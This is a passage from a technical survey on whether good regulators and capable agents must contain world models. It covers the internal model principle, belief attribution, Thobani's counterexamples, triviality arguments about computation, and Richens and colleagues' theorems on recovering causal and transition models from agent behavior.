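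A theorem that covers every regulator must also cover very simple ones. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and no choice of action. Its single belief is the entire regulating set, R. The observer interprets the doorstop as reasoning that the door is now in R, that any state in R leads to another state in R, and that the door will therefore still be in R at the next step. R and the model of the door may both be complicated, but neither depends on anything that changes in the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. The feedforward compensator also has only one state, so no observer could attribute a changing belief to it either.

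The other extreme is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. We would expect the beliefs attributed to the detective to match what the detective has learned. Virgo and colleagues explain the difference by how "intertwined" a system is with its environment, and place most interesting systems between the two extremes.

The integrator is an intermediate case. Let w be one of the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), set g = 1, and accept errors up to 1. The integrator's next state is u + e = w₁, which is also the next value of w₂, so from the first step onward its state equals w₂. An observer can read state 1 as the belief that w = (0, 1), state −1 as the belief that w = (0, −1), and state 0 as the belief that w is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). From state 0, an error of 1 rules out (−1, 0).

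| Controller | Attributed belief | Long-run errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently off | w is one of the four points | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Integrator | the value of w₂ | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Four-step controller | the value of w | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

All three controllers are good regulators under this goal. The beliefs attributed to the integrator are substantial and change with the evidence. Yet it regulates worse than the controller that is off, because the information in its state is one step too old to be useful as a command. A belief map can therefore be far from trivial without helping the system to regulate.

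### Is the theorem empty?

Since the theorem is an equivalence, "has beliefs that keep its goal satisfied" is only another way of saying "regulates". Knowing that an unknown system is a good regulator, we can't use the theorem to infer anything more about what is inside it. Thobani's complaint that the older theorems define a model too permissively seems to apply even more strongly here.

McGregor and colleagues strengthen this worry by proving that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. The observer only has to attribute to the system the belief that any deviation from its actual behavior would permanently ruin its chance of success. They call this a kind of "no-go theorem" because no test of behavior alone can separate agents from other deterministic systems. Neither this result nor the companion paper *Formalising the intentional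 stance 2* (2025) covers internal states, whereas a belief map has to fit how those states change.

Virgo and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say models belong to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer decides where the system ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical advice that designers should always begin by building a model. But they deny that the attribution is arbitrary. Following Dennett, they hold that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are "real" properties of the system.

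An observer might try to interpret the integrator's state u as the belief that the disturbance currently equals u. This interpretation is consistent if the exosystem generates constants, because an error of zero then leaves both u and the disturbance unchanged. It is inconsistent if the exosystem has a four-step cycle. In that case, u = 1 would be the belief that w = (1, 0). An error of zero would confirm this belief and leave u at 1, but w would move to (0, 1), which the unchanged belief excludes. The observer can propose any interpretation, but the integrator's rule and the exosystem's rule determine whether it is consistent. This result agrees with the linear theorem, under which an integrator models constants but not oscillations.

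So belief maps can be informative about particular systems even though the theorem by itself is not. The remaining problem is which attributions to take seriously. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), philosophers in Dennett's tradition require that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. The doorstop fails this test, since its shape and friction explain everything it does. The four-step controller probably fails too, because its update rule is shorter than any description of its beliefs. The detective passes easily. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet make this comparison. They suspect the answer will involve limits on what a system can remember and compute.

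Virgo and colleagues suggest reducing the observer's role by studying all possible choices of boundary and goal together, scoring them numerically, or arguing on biological grounds that some goals, such as an organism's own survival, are more fundamental than others. A simple score would be how much information the controller's state carries about the environment's state. If the four points in the last table are equally likely, the score is 0 bits for the controller that is off, 1.5 bits for the integrator and 2 bits for the four-step controller. This separates the doorstop from the rest, but it ranks the integrator above the off controller, even though the off controller regulates better. A theorem could show that a regulator needs its beliefs only if it linked such a score to performance, which the 2025 theorem doesn't do.

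## Which notions imply which, and which are too easy to satisfy

The definitions so far differ in what the model is a model of and in where one would have to look for it.

| Notion | Thing modeled | Where the model sits | What has to match | What delivers it | Can it be trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-copy (linear) | The exosystem's persistent modes | The controller's update rule | The modes, once per regulated error | Robust regulation by error feedback in a stable linear loop | Yes, if every mode decays or the plant needs no correction |
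| Generator (nonlinear) | The correction the plant requires | The controller's rule and readout together | The command at zero error | Error feedback and exact regulation | Yes, if the same constant command always works |
| Output-driven model (Sontag) | The external signals | Part of the system, after a change of coordinates | A readout that reproduces every signal | Adaptation, signal detection and some technical conditions | Only if there is just one constant signal |
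| Inclusion (behavioral) | A set of disturbance signals | The loop as a whole | The loop's laws allow every signal with zero error | Regulation by a linear system | Yes, if the laws allow everything |
| Function (Conant and Ashby) | The system's present state | The regulator's response | One response for each state | Lowest outcome entropy without needless randomness | Yes, if the response is constant |
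| Faithful copy | The exosystem | The controller's states on the attractor | The states, one to one, and the update rules | Internal stability, perfect regulation, feedback structure and detectability | Only if the exosystem has one state |
| Homomorphic image | The joint system, or the environment alone | The controller's states once regulation succeeds | The update rules, after merging states | Perfect regulation and feedback structure; for the environment alone, its state must also determine the controller's | Yes, one state is enough |
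| Output-preserving quotient | A chosen output | The merged states of a finite system | All future outputs | A calculation from the system's rule | Only if the output never changes |
| Consistent beliefs | An environment that the observer specifies | An observer's reading of the controller's states | The beliefs and the evidence | Any successful regulation | Yes |

Five of these notions are related as follows. An arrow from one notion to another means that the first implies the second.

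```
    faithful copy
          |
          v
  homomorphic image  ------>  consistent beliefs
          ^                           ^
          |                           |
 p-copy, stable loop  ----->  behavioral inclusion
```

### From copies to images to beliefs

Every faithful copy is a homomorphic image, one in which the map merges nothing.

A homomorphic image isn't always a faithful copy. A two-state counter that switches between "even" and "odd" at each step is a homomorphic image of the four-step cycle under the map that merges w with −w. It isn't a faithful copy, because no one-to-one map takes four states to two.

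A homomorphic image of the environment is also a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because if the environment's state determines the controller's state, it also determines the command. Thobani makes the same point about Wonham's criteria, which are stronger still. The converse fails because the current command may not determine the next one. In the four-step example at g = 1, w determines the command, but a command of 0 is sometimes followed by −1 and sometimes by 1.

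If a controller is a homomorphic image of its environment, an observer can also assign it consistent beliefs by reading each controller state as the set of environment states that map to it. Virgo and colleagues describe this by saying that "being a model" implies "having a model".

For the converse, let the environment alternate between day and night, and let the controller count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again. Consider these four pairs:

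(0, day), (1, night), (2, day), (3, night)

The pairs form a cycle, so their set is forward-closed. By a lemma of Virgo and colleagues, every forward-closed set gives a consistent belief map. An observer can therefore read controller states 0 and 2 as certainty that it is day, and 1 and 3 as certainty that it is night. But a map from the environment to the controller would have to send "day" to both 0 and 2, so no such map exists.

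Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 would repair this example, but merging doesn't help with the four-step controller when errors up to 1 are acceptable. The beliefs attributed to that controller were overlapping squares. If two squares overlap, some environment state is compatible with both corresponding controller states, so those two states would have to merge. Since neighboring squares overlap, all the controller's states would merge into one.

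Consistency alone is even easier to satisfy. The set of all joint states is always forward-closed, so an observer can interpret any controller in any environment as always treating everything as possible.

### Where the linear and behavioral notions fit

The p-copy condition concerns the controller's rule F, while a homomorphic image concerns the states that the controller actually visits. In a stable loop the two are connected. Suppose that the exosystem follows w(t+1) = Q w(t) and that none of its modes decay. The controller's state then settles to some linear function of w, which we can write as Πw. If the controller satisfies the p-copy condition, the error is zero in this steady state, so one step takes Πw to FΠw. But the exosystem is now at Qw, so the controller must be at ΠQw. Therefore

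FΠ = ΠQ,

and Π is a homomorphism from the exosystem onto the states that the controller visits.

This image may be trivial even if F contains the whole rule, so a p-copy doesn't imply a faithful copy. For example, the four-step controller can be connected to the plant e(t) = v(t) + v(t−2) − g·u(t), in which every four-step disturbance cancels itself. The loop is stable and F is still J, but the plant needs no correction, so ŵ settles at (0, 0).

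A faithful copy doesn't imply a p-copy either. With two regulated errors and equal gains, a single oscillator is a faithful copy of the exosystem, but a p-copy requires two copies. A homomorphic image need not contain even one copy, as in the controller for the squared disturbance.

If the required command depends only on the exosystem's state, the nonlinear generator is a homomorphic image that must also have a readout producing this command.

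The p-copy condition implies the behavioral inclusion, because a stable linear loop regulates exactly when the inclusion holds. The converse fails, because the feedforward compensator at g = 1 satisfies the inclusion without containing any copy.

The inclusion in turn implies consistent beliefs, provided that the loop has states and a deterministic update rule. For every disturbance in the class, the loop then has a trajectory on which the error is always zero. The set of joint states on all these trajectories is forward-closed, because each state's successor lies on the same trajectory, so the set gives a belief map. The converse fails for a controller that is permanently off. If the exosystem starts at (0, 0), the error stays at zero, and this one joint state is enough for a belief map. But the loop's law is e = v, so only the zero disturbance keeps the error at zero.

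In general, neither the inclusion nor the homomorphic image implies the other. The controller that uses three heating units in turn satisfies the inclusion but isn't an image of the environment alone. Conversely, an oscillator that is in step with the exosystem but sends its command to an unplugged heater is a perfect image of the exosystem, yet the error equals the whole disturbance.

### Thobani's argument

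These implications show which notions are stronger, but the strongest might still be too weak. Thobani's argument that this is so runs roughly as follows:

1. The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle show that regulators contain models only in the sense of their own formal definitions.
2. Wonham's definition, the stronger of the two, has two criteria. The controller must run on its own while regulation is perfect, and a one-to-one function must take exosystem states to controller states.
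3. Some systems meet both criteria but use no model.
4. A real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system, and an agent can use these predictions to guide its behavior.
5. So the theorems give no evidence that a good regulator needs a real model.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Thobani supports with two examples. One is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem's state consists of the height of the ground under the front wheel and the change in height over the next step. This change halves at every step until it is smaller than 0.1, then drops to zero (for example, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0), after which the ground is level. Regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level. The controller is the spring, whose length depends one to one on the force on it, and therefore on the height of the ground. The spring's states correspond to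 those of the ground, but only because the ground determines them at every moment.

A defender could object that Wonham's theorem covers only the states with zero error, which here means level ground. There the spring mirrors only the fact that a height stays constant. An integrator contains the same model, but it keeps its value when it receives no error, whereas the spring extends if someone lifts the wheel off the ground.

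One could therefore exclude the spring by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies that anyone who cites the theorem as evidence about brains would then have to check that brains meet this condition, and that the condition would not exclude a rock on a beach.

The waves at this beach alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, and later waves don't affect it. It also contains a clock, for example because it is radioactive. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* simplifies the clock so that it shows only whether the number of hours since the first wave is even or odd. The rock's state then determines the current wave:

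| Rock's location | Even hour | Odd hour |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High | Low |
| Seabed | Low | High |

If we merge the two rock states that go with a high wave, and likewise the two that go with a low wave, the merged states alternate exactly as the waves do, so they form a faithful copy. The same construction works for other exosystems. For the four-step cycle, a mark j from 0 to 3 on the rock records the starting position, i counts the steps since then, and we merge all states in which i + j has the same remainder after division by 4.

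Thobani argues that to predict the waves from the rock, a person would need a way to recognize the merged states without looking at the waves. The clock in Thobani's version never repeats, so each merged state covers an infinite list of clock readings. This argument seems too strong here, since anyone can check whether a number is even. But a person who predicts the waves this way must already know that they alternate, because the rock supplies only the starting point and the time that has passed.

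A definition should allow some merging. In the controller with three heating units, merging the states that differ only in the unit number gives a copy of the exosystem that the controller uses, because ŵ sets the command, whereas the merged states of the rock have no effect on anything.

Premise 4 is more open to dispute, and Thobani offers it only as an initial suggestion. A control theorist could reply that "model" is a technical term with no link to representation, but would then concede the conclusion to anyone who wants a model for planning. Thobani notes that many researchers value internal models because they let an organism consider an action's consequences without performing it. Thobani also considers requiring that a model work with no outside influence, but thinks this may be too strict. A controller with error feedback is always open to correction.

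### Two unconnected clocks

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* uses the example of two correct clocks in different towns against the abstract theorem, and the same example can also test the other notions. Suppose one clock is the four-step exosystem and the other is an oscillator that follows the same rule, ŵ(t+1) = Jŵ(t), and receives no error signal. The error is again e = w₁ − ŵ₁. If both start at (1, 0), the error is always zero, and an onlooker might think that one regulates the other. If the oscillator starts at (0, 1) instead, the error repeats 1, 1, −1, −1 and never shrinks.

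The oscillator satisfies the p-copy condition, because its rule is J. It also satisfies the behavioral inclusion. The law of the pair is

e(t+2) + e(t) = v(t+2) + v(t),

and setting the error to zero leaves exactly the exosystem's signals. The linear and behavioral theorems exclude the pair only because they also require stability, and here nothing removes an initial error.

If we consider only the joint states with ŵ = w, the oscillator is a faithful copy of the exosystem, and therefore a homomorphic image of it. Wonham's theorem excludes the oscillator only because it requires every starting state to lead to the attractor. The theorem about beliefs does not require this. If the goal is for the two clocks to agree, the states with ŵ = w form a regulating set, so each clock counts as a good regulator of the other, although neither affects the other.

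Whether this case is trivial under Baltieri and colleagues' definition depends only on which starting positions the analyst allows, since the clocks are the same either way. They call a model trivial if the modeled system splits into the model and a remainder that evolves separately, so that the model's state gives no information about the remainder. If w and ŵ can start in any combination, the oscillator is a trivial model of the pair. If they always start together, the oscillator's state determines w completely, so it is not trivial.

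Shifting w still distinguishes the four-step regulator from the oscillator, because the regulator's ŵ catches up and the oscillator doesn't. The regulator's ŵ also affects the error, but the abstract theorem doesn't require the controller to affect its environment at all, as *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* points out.

### Rocks that compute

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem with computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a "simple mapping account", on which a physical system performs a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes their transitions match. On this account, a rock warming in the sun computes, because a mapping that sends the temperatures T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, takes the rock through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1.

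The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalized this in 1988. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. If we call a rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after 12:00 A, and its states during the second, fourth and sixth minutes B, the rock runs through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. The same kind of labeling works for any finite automaton without inputs, so every rock implements all of them.

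Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's mapping reproduces only a single run. A real implementation would go from state A to state B however it had reached A, and the transitions that never occur in the run must be right too. Putnam's rock fails because a change in its surroundings could have sent it into a different state. But Chalmers finds that this requirement is still easy to meet. Any system with a reliable clock and a "dial", a part that stays where it is set, implements every inputless automaton. Thobani's rock has both, with its location as the dial.

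Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds, because they have almost no structure. Each one only follows fixed sequences of states that end in cycles. This lack of structure explains much of the trouble with the abstract internal model principle. Under error feedback, the controller is an automaton without inputs while the error is zero. Wonham's copy concerns only this situation, which is where a match is easiest to find.

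Including inputs makes a match harder, because the system must respond correctly to every possible input, even those it never receives. The four-step controller has a definite response to every error, which brings ŵ back into step, while the rock and the unconnected oscillator have no response to errors.

Even for automata with inputs, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the simpler machine also implements the prime tester. Chalmers therefore also requires that the parts of the automaton correspond to separate parts of the physical system, which interact in the right way. The linear theorem's p copies come closer to meeting this requirement than Wonham's copy does, because with two regulated errors and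 unrelated gains the controller needs two oscillators that can move independently.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects the appeal to what a system would have done. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Maudlin's, that blocking a currently idle connection shouldn't change anyone's conscious experience. Even if this worry is sound for consciousness, it doesn't apply to regulators, because a regulator's task is to handle a whole class of disturbances, most of which never occur.

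The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other ways to restrict the mappings:

- Copeland objects to mappings that someone constructs after the fact to fit a computation chosen in advance. The mapping should come from the physical system and then stay fixed. Thobani groups the rock's states by looking at the waves, so this excludes his grouping, but not a rule about even and odd hours that someone settled beforehand.
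- Godfrey-Smith requires that states in the same group be physically similar. A rock on the beach and a rock on the seabed are not.
- Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require that each physical state be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. The rock's unsimplified clock also shows how many high waves there have been, so it is too informative.

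Anderson and Piccinini's condition may be too strict for regulators. The controller with three heating units might also fail it, because the unit number carries some information about which cycle the controller is in.

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, accepts that mappings are easy to find but denies that this undermines computational theories of mind. The argument against those theories assumes that anything that implements the right computation has a mind, and Schweizer rejects this assumption. A bucket of water may implement the same computation as a brain, but it doesn't use language or make plans, so there is nothing for the computation to explain.

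Control theorists could respond to Thobani in the same way. They could grant that the rock contains a model of the waves and point out that the rock regulates nothing. In a real regulator, the model helps explain why the error stays at zero. This position is coherent, but it makes "contains a model" a very weak claim, from which nobody could infer that a system can plan or simulate.

### Four requirements

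The counterexamples suggest four requirements for a model worth the name:

- **Nontrivial.** The model's state must distinguish between environment states that can occur. This excludes the doorstop and the one-state image.
- **Located in the agent.** It must be possible to find the model in the agent's own states and rules, without looking at the environment to decide which states belong together. This excludes Thobani's grouping of the rock's states.
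- **Causally used.** Changing the model's state must change what the agent does, in a way that affects how well it does it. This excludes the oscillator with the unplugged heater.
- **Predictive beyond the behavior already observed.** The model must give correct answers about situations that have not come up, including the results of actions the agent didn't take. This excludes the spring, which has no state for ground that the wheel has yet to reach.

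In the next table, "yes" means that the definition guarantees the property, not just that some systems that satisfy the definition have it.

| Notion | Nontrivial | In the agent | Causally used | Predictive beyond observed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-copy in a stable loop | If the required command varies | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nonlinear generator | If the required command varies | Yes | Yes | Partly |
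| Output-driven model | If the signals vary | Only in new coordinates | No | Partly |
| Behavioral inclusion | No | No | No | No |
| Function of the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faithful copy | If the exosystem has several states | Yes, unless the analyst merges states | No | Partly |
| Homomorphic image | No | Yes, unless the analyst merges states | No | No |
| Output-preserving quotient | If the output varies | No | No | Partly |
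| Consistent beliefs | No | No | No | No |

The p-copy and the nonlinear generator do best. The p-copy is causally used because the loop is stable. If one of the controller's persistent modes had no effect on the commands, nothing would correct it, and its motion would never die out. The faithful copy scores lower on causal use because its definition refers only to matching states and rules, which the unconnected oscillator also has.

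"Partly" in the last column means that the model covers signals beyond those the controller has encountered, but not the effects of other actions. The rule J applies to every amplitude and phase, so the four-step controller can cancel a disturbance that starts at w = (3, −2) even if it has never encountered one that large.

Suppose regulation has succeeded, ŵ is (1, 0), and we want to know what the error would be if the controller sent 0 instead of 1. Without a correction, the error equals the disturbance, g·ŵ₁, which is 1 if g = 1 and 0.5 if g = 0.5. The controller has the same rule and state in both cases, so no readout of its state could give the right answer in both.

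## Recovering a world model from an agent's behavior across many goals

A regulator with a single goal may need very little information, because only what is relevant to that goal matters. Several theorists have therefore considered agents that do many tasks well, instead of regulators that control one variable. The more tasks an agent can do well, the more its behavior has to depend on how its environment works.

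### Storing information before learning the goal

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth repairs Conant and Ashby's theorem by splitting the process into two rounds. The regulator first receives data X about the system's state S and keeps only a summary M. It then receives data Y and chooses its response using only M and Y. Y determines the "game", meaning which responses are good in which states.

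Suppose X shows which of the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) the exosystem is at. If the regulator always has to output w₁, M can treat (0, 1) and (0, −1) alike. If Y determines whether the regulator has to output w₁ or w₂, M has to distinguish all four points.

When X leaves the state uncertain, the relevant quantity is the posterior, the probability distribution over S given X. Wentworth requires a "sufficiently rich" set of games, meaning that for any two values of X that give different posteriors, the best play must differ for some Y. The games therefore have to test degrees of confidence too. For example, Y could offer a bet worth taking only above 75% confidence that w₁ = 1, which would separate 60% confidence from 90%.

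The theorem is that if the regulator plays every game optimally and M holds as little information as possible, then M is isomorphic to the posterior. The argument is simplest when there is only one optimal strategy. Two values of X with the same posterior then lead to the same play in every game, so the smallest M takes the same value for both. If their posteriors differ, at least one game requires different play, so M must differ too. This second step holds even when M isn't minimal, so a regulator that stores more than it needs still stores the posterior, perhaps along with irrelevant details such as the time of day.

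A critic on the same forum considered this an easy corollary of the known fact that the posterior is the smallest sufficient statistic, meaning the smallest summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. The critic added that an agent with one fixed goal only has to predict how well each option serves that goal. This is why the theorem is compatible with model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their effects.

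The criticism is fair with respect to the mathematics. But Wentworth adds conditions under which a regulator needs such a summary, and we learn much more about regulators from these conditions than from the 1970 theorem. Still, M is a belief about S, and if S is only the present state, M need not contain anything about how that state changes or how the regulator's actions affect it.

### Adapting to a changed environment

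Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that still decides well after its environment changes. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its causes. The agent may observe some of the variables before making one decision. Its payoff, or utility, depends on the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect any variable that affects the payoff. Classifying an image meets this condition because the chosen label doesn't change the image.

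The changes are local interventions, which alter one or more variables without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing a variable at some value. They can also be mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred. It is assumed to be competent, meaning that for every such mixture, its regret (the gap between its expected utility and the best possible) is at most δ.

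Richens and Everitt also assume that no single policy is optimal for every setting of the environment's probabilities, which excludes problems where doing nothing is always best. They prove that for almost all the remaining problems, an optimal agent's decisions determine all the arrows and probabilities in the network of variables that influence the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned problems, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average, and so has no effect on the best decision. If δ is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered network may lack some weak arrows. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

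The extraction works by finding the point where the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose an agent decides whether to heat a greenhouse overnight. Heating gains 1 if the night is cold and loses 1 if it is mild, and not heating gives 0. We want to know p, the probability of a cold night if someone makes the sky clear. We tell the agent that this will happen with probability q, and that otherwise someone will make the night mild. The expected gain from heating is

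q·(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1,

so an optimal agent starts heating when q reaches 1/(2p). If it starts at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. (If p is below one half, the agent never heats, and we mix in a cold night instead of a mild one.) Repeating this with an overcast sky gives a second probability. If the two differ, the sky affects the temperature, which a mere correlation between clear skies and cold nights could not establish.

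An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875. The estimate of p then lies between 0.73 and 0.89.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. When regret could be as large as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still identified the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow.

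Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem". But most control problems violate its condition on decisions, because each decision affects what the next one has to deal with, as when a heater changes the temperature. They expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases, since the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Choosing between goals

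In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let actions change the state of the environment, and vary the agent's goals instead of the environment itself. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities, with bounded error, for every action in every state.

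The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent can also receive a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each goal and each history of states and actions. The competence assumption is that for every goal up to depth n, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem says that anyone who has the policy can then compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

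|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.042. Even with δ = 0.9, which allows an agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, it is at most 0.13. We can therefore learn a lot from long goals, even about an agent that usually fails at them. But for rare transitions, the error may be large compared with P, so the agent need not have learned about them.

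To see how the extraction works, suppose a heater starts with probability 0.7 when the agent presses its switch. We offer the agent a choice between two sequences:

- show a green light, then press the switch ten times, with at most k starts
- show a red light, then press the switch ten times, with more than k starts

The agent can't influence whether the heater starts, so it should pick the more likely sequence. Its first action, the choice of light, shows which one it picked.

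| k | Chance of at most k starts | Chance of more than k starts | Best light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

We raise k from 0 and note where the agent switches from red to green. An optimal agent switches at k = 7, which gives the estimate 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely sequence if that sequence is at least half as likely as the other, so the agent may switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. More presses narrow this range. We don't have to run the heater, because the procedure uses only the policy's first action for each goal.

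Achieving these goals is close to answering questions about P, which makes the theorem less surprising. The proof needs competence at only a small set of them, but an agent could be good at many useful tasks and still handle these comparisons badly. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient. Which everyday tasks would be sufficient is an open question that matters for applying the theorem to an agent that has never faced these comparisons.

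The two theorems by Richens and his coauthors also differ in what can be recovered from an agent's behavior. Suppose a state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change at the same time, and X causes Y. The transition probabilities would usually be the same if Y caused X, so an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing which variable causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone may intervene on one of them. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

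### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method of recovering the transition probabilities from the agent's policy could do better. They consider a myopic agent, which is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", and show that its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

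This is because such a policy shows only which action is best for reaching each set of states. All these choices would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effect, and in that environment the probability of reaching a given state could be anything from 0 to 1. In the heater example, a myopic agent's behavior might show that pressing the switch is at least as likely to start the heater as not pressing it, but not whether the chance is 70% or 7%.

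An agent that only ever ranks its immediate options can be optimal even if no model of their effects can be recovered from its behavior. This is similar to the critic's point about fixed goals.

### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behavior, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

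| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence assumption. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents. For agents trained for only 500 steps, using deeper goals barely improved the estimates, presumably because those agents had learned inaccurate probabilities, which deeper goals can't correct.

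All the agents were model-based, meaning that each learned explicit transition probabilities and planned with them. The extraction procedure had no access to those probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test the more striking claim that an agent trained without an explicit model must contain one too.

### What "contains" means here

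In these theorems, an agent contains a world model if an outsider could compute the model from the agent's policy. The agent doesn't have to represent the model internally or use it. For example, a huge table could list the right action for every goal and history. An outsider would recover the same probabilities from the table as from an agent that plans, although nothing in the table makes predictions. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They don't prove that the agent plans with it, and they make no claims about what the agent knows.

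The conference version of the paper has a different title, *General agents need world models*. "Need" is fair in the sense that no policy can be this competent without encoding the transition probabilities, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the agent must consult a model when it acts.

Recoverability is still a much stronger notion than most of those in the earlier sections. The extraction procedure is the same for all agents and environments, so nobody can tailor it to the answer, as Thobani did when he grouped the rock's states by looking at the waves. The recovered model also has to match the true environment within the error bound, whereas an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to almost anything. Richens and colleagues draw this contrast with theorems that explain an agent's choices by assigning it beliefs and desires, which may assign a world model even to an agent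 that acts at random. Unlike the rule J, the recovered model also covers actions that the agent doesn't take. Of the four requirements for a genuine model, only causal use remains unproved.

Finding out whether an agent uses a model requires looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity encoded the state of the board. When the experimenters changed this encoding, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even for boards unlike any in the training data. Richens and colleagues object that treating this kind of consistency as proof of a world model risks circularity, because a system that responds correctly to interventions must already have a causal model. This would be a problem for a theorem that assumed consistency, but an experimenter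 can test for it instead, since the predictions might have failed to change.

An outsider may also recover too little when an agent knows a lot about its environment but plans badly, because the agent's choices then don't meet the competence assumption.

### Why feedback can replace a model

In the thermostat example, g can be recovered because the competence assumption covers more than one goal. Let the target for the error be r instead of zero. A feedforward compensator whose designer knows g can send u = (v − r)/g. Its commands for r = 0 and r = 1 differ by 1/g, so anyone who compares them can compute g. This comparison would be impossible with one fixed target and an unknown disturbance.

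An integrator can also be given a target r if it adds up e − r instead of e. Suppose it has settled at r = 0, and the target changes to 1. Its next command is lower by 1 whatever g is. This is the right change if g = 1, but if g = 0.5 the command should fall by 2, and the integrator reaches that value only by continuing to correct for the errors it measures. An outsider who assumed that the integrator was competent at one-step changes would infer that g = 1, whatever its actual value.

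An integrator can eventually reach any constant target, for any g between 0 and 2, without its policy containing g. It fails only at goals that require the right error immediately. The goals in the 2025 proof are similarly demanding because the agent must commit to one of two sequences before it can try anything. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might face this demand if repeated attempts were too dangerous.

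"General agents contain world models" presents its theorem as a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior doesn't need internal representations. The integrator supports Brooks's view for tasks where the agent can easily correct its mistakes, while the theorem supports the opposite view for tasks where a wrong first choice can't be undone. A claim that capable agents must contain world models should therefore specify how much trial and error the tasks allow.

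### Extensions and uses of the theorem

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and follows a deterministic policy. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops related theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

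AI researchers also cite the theorem as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, says the theorem establishes world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". The theorem supports this claim for models that an outsider could recover from the agent's behavior. It gives no reason to train a separate simulator, because a policy that meets the assumption already encodes the transition probabilities, however it was trained. A separate simulator may well be useful, but experiments would have to show that.

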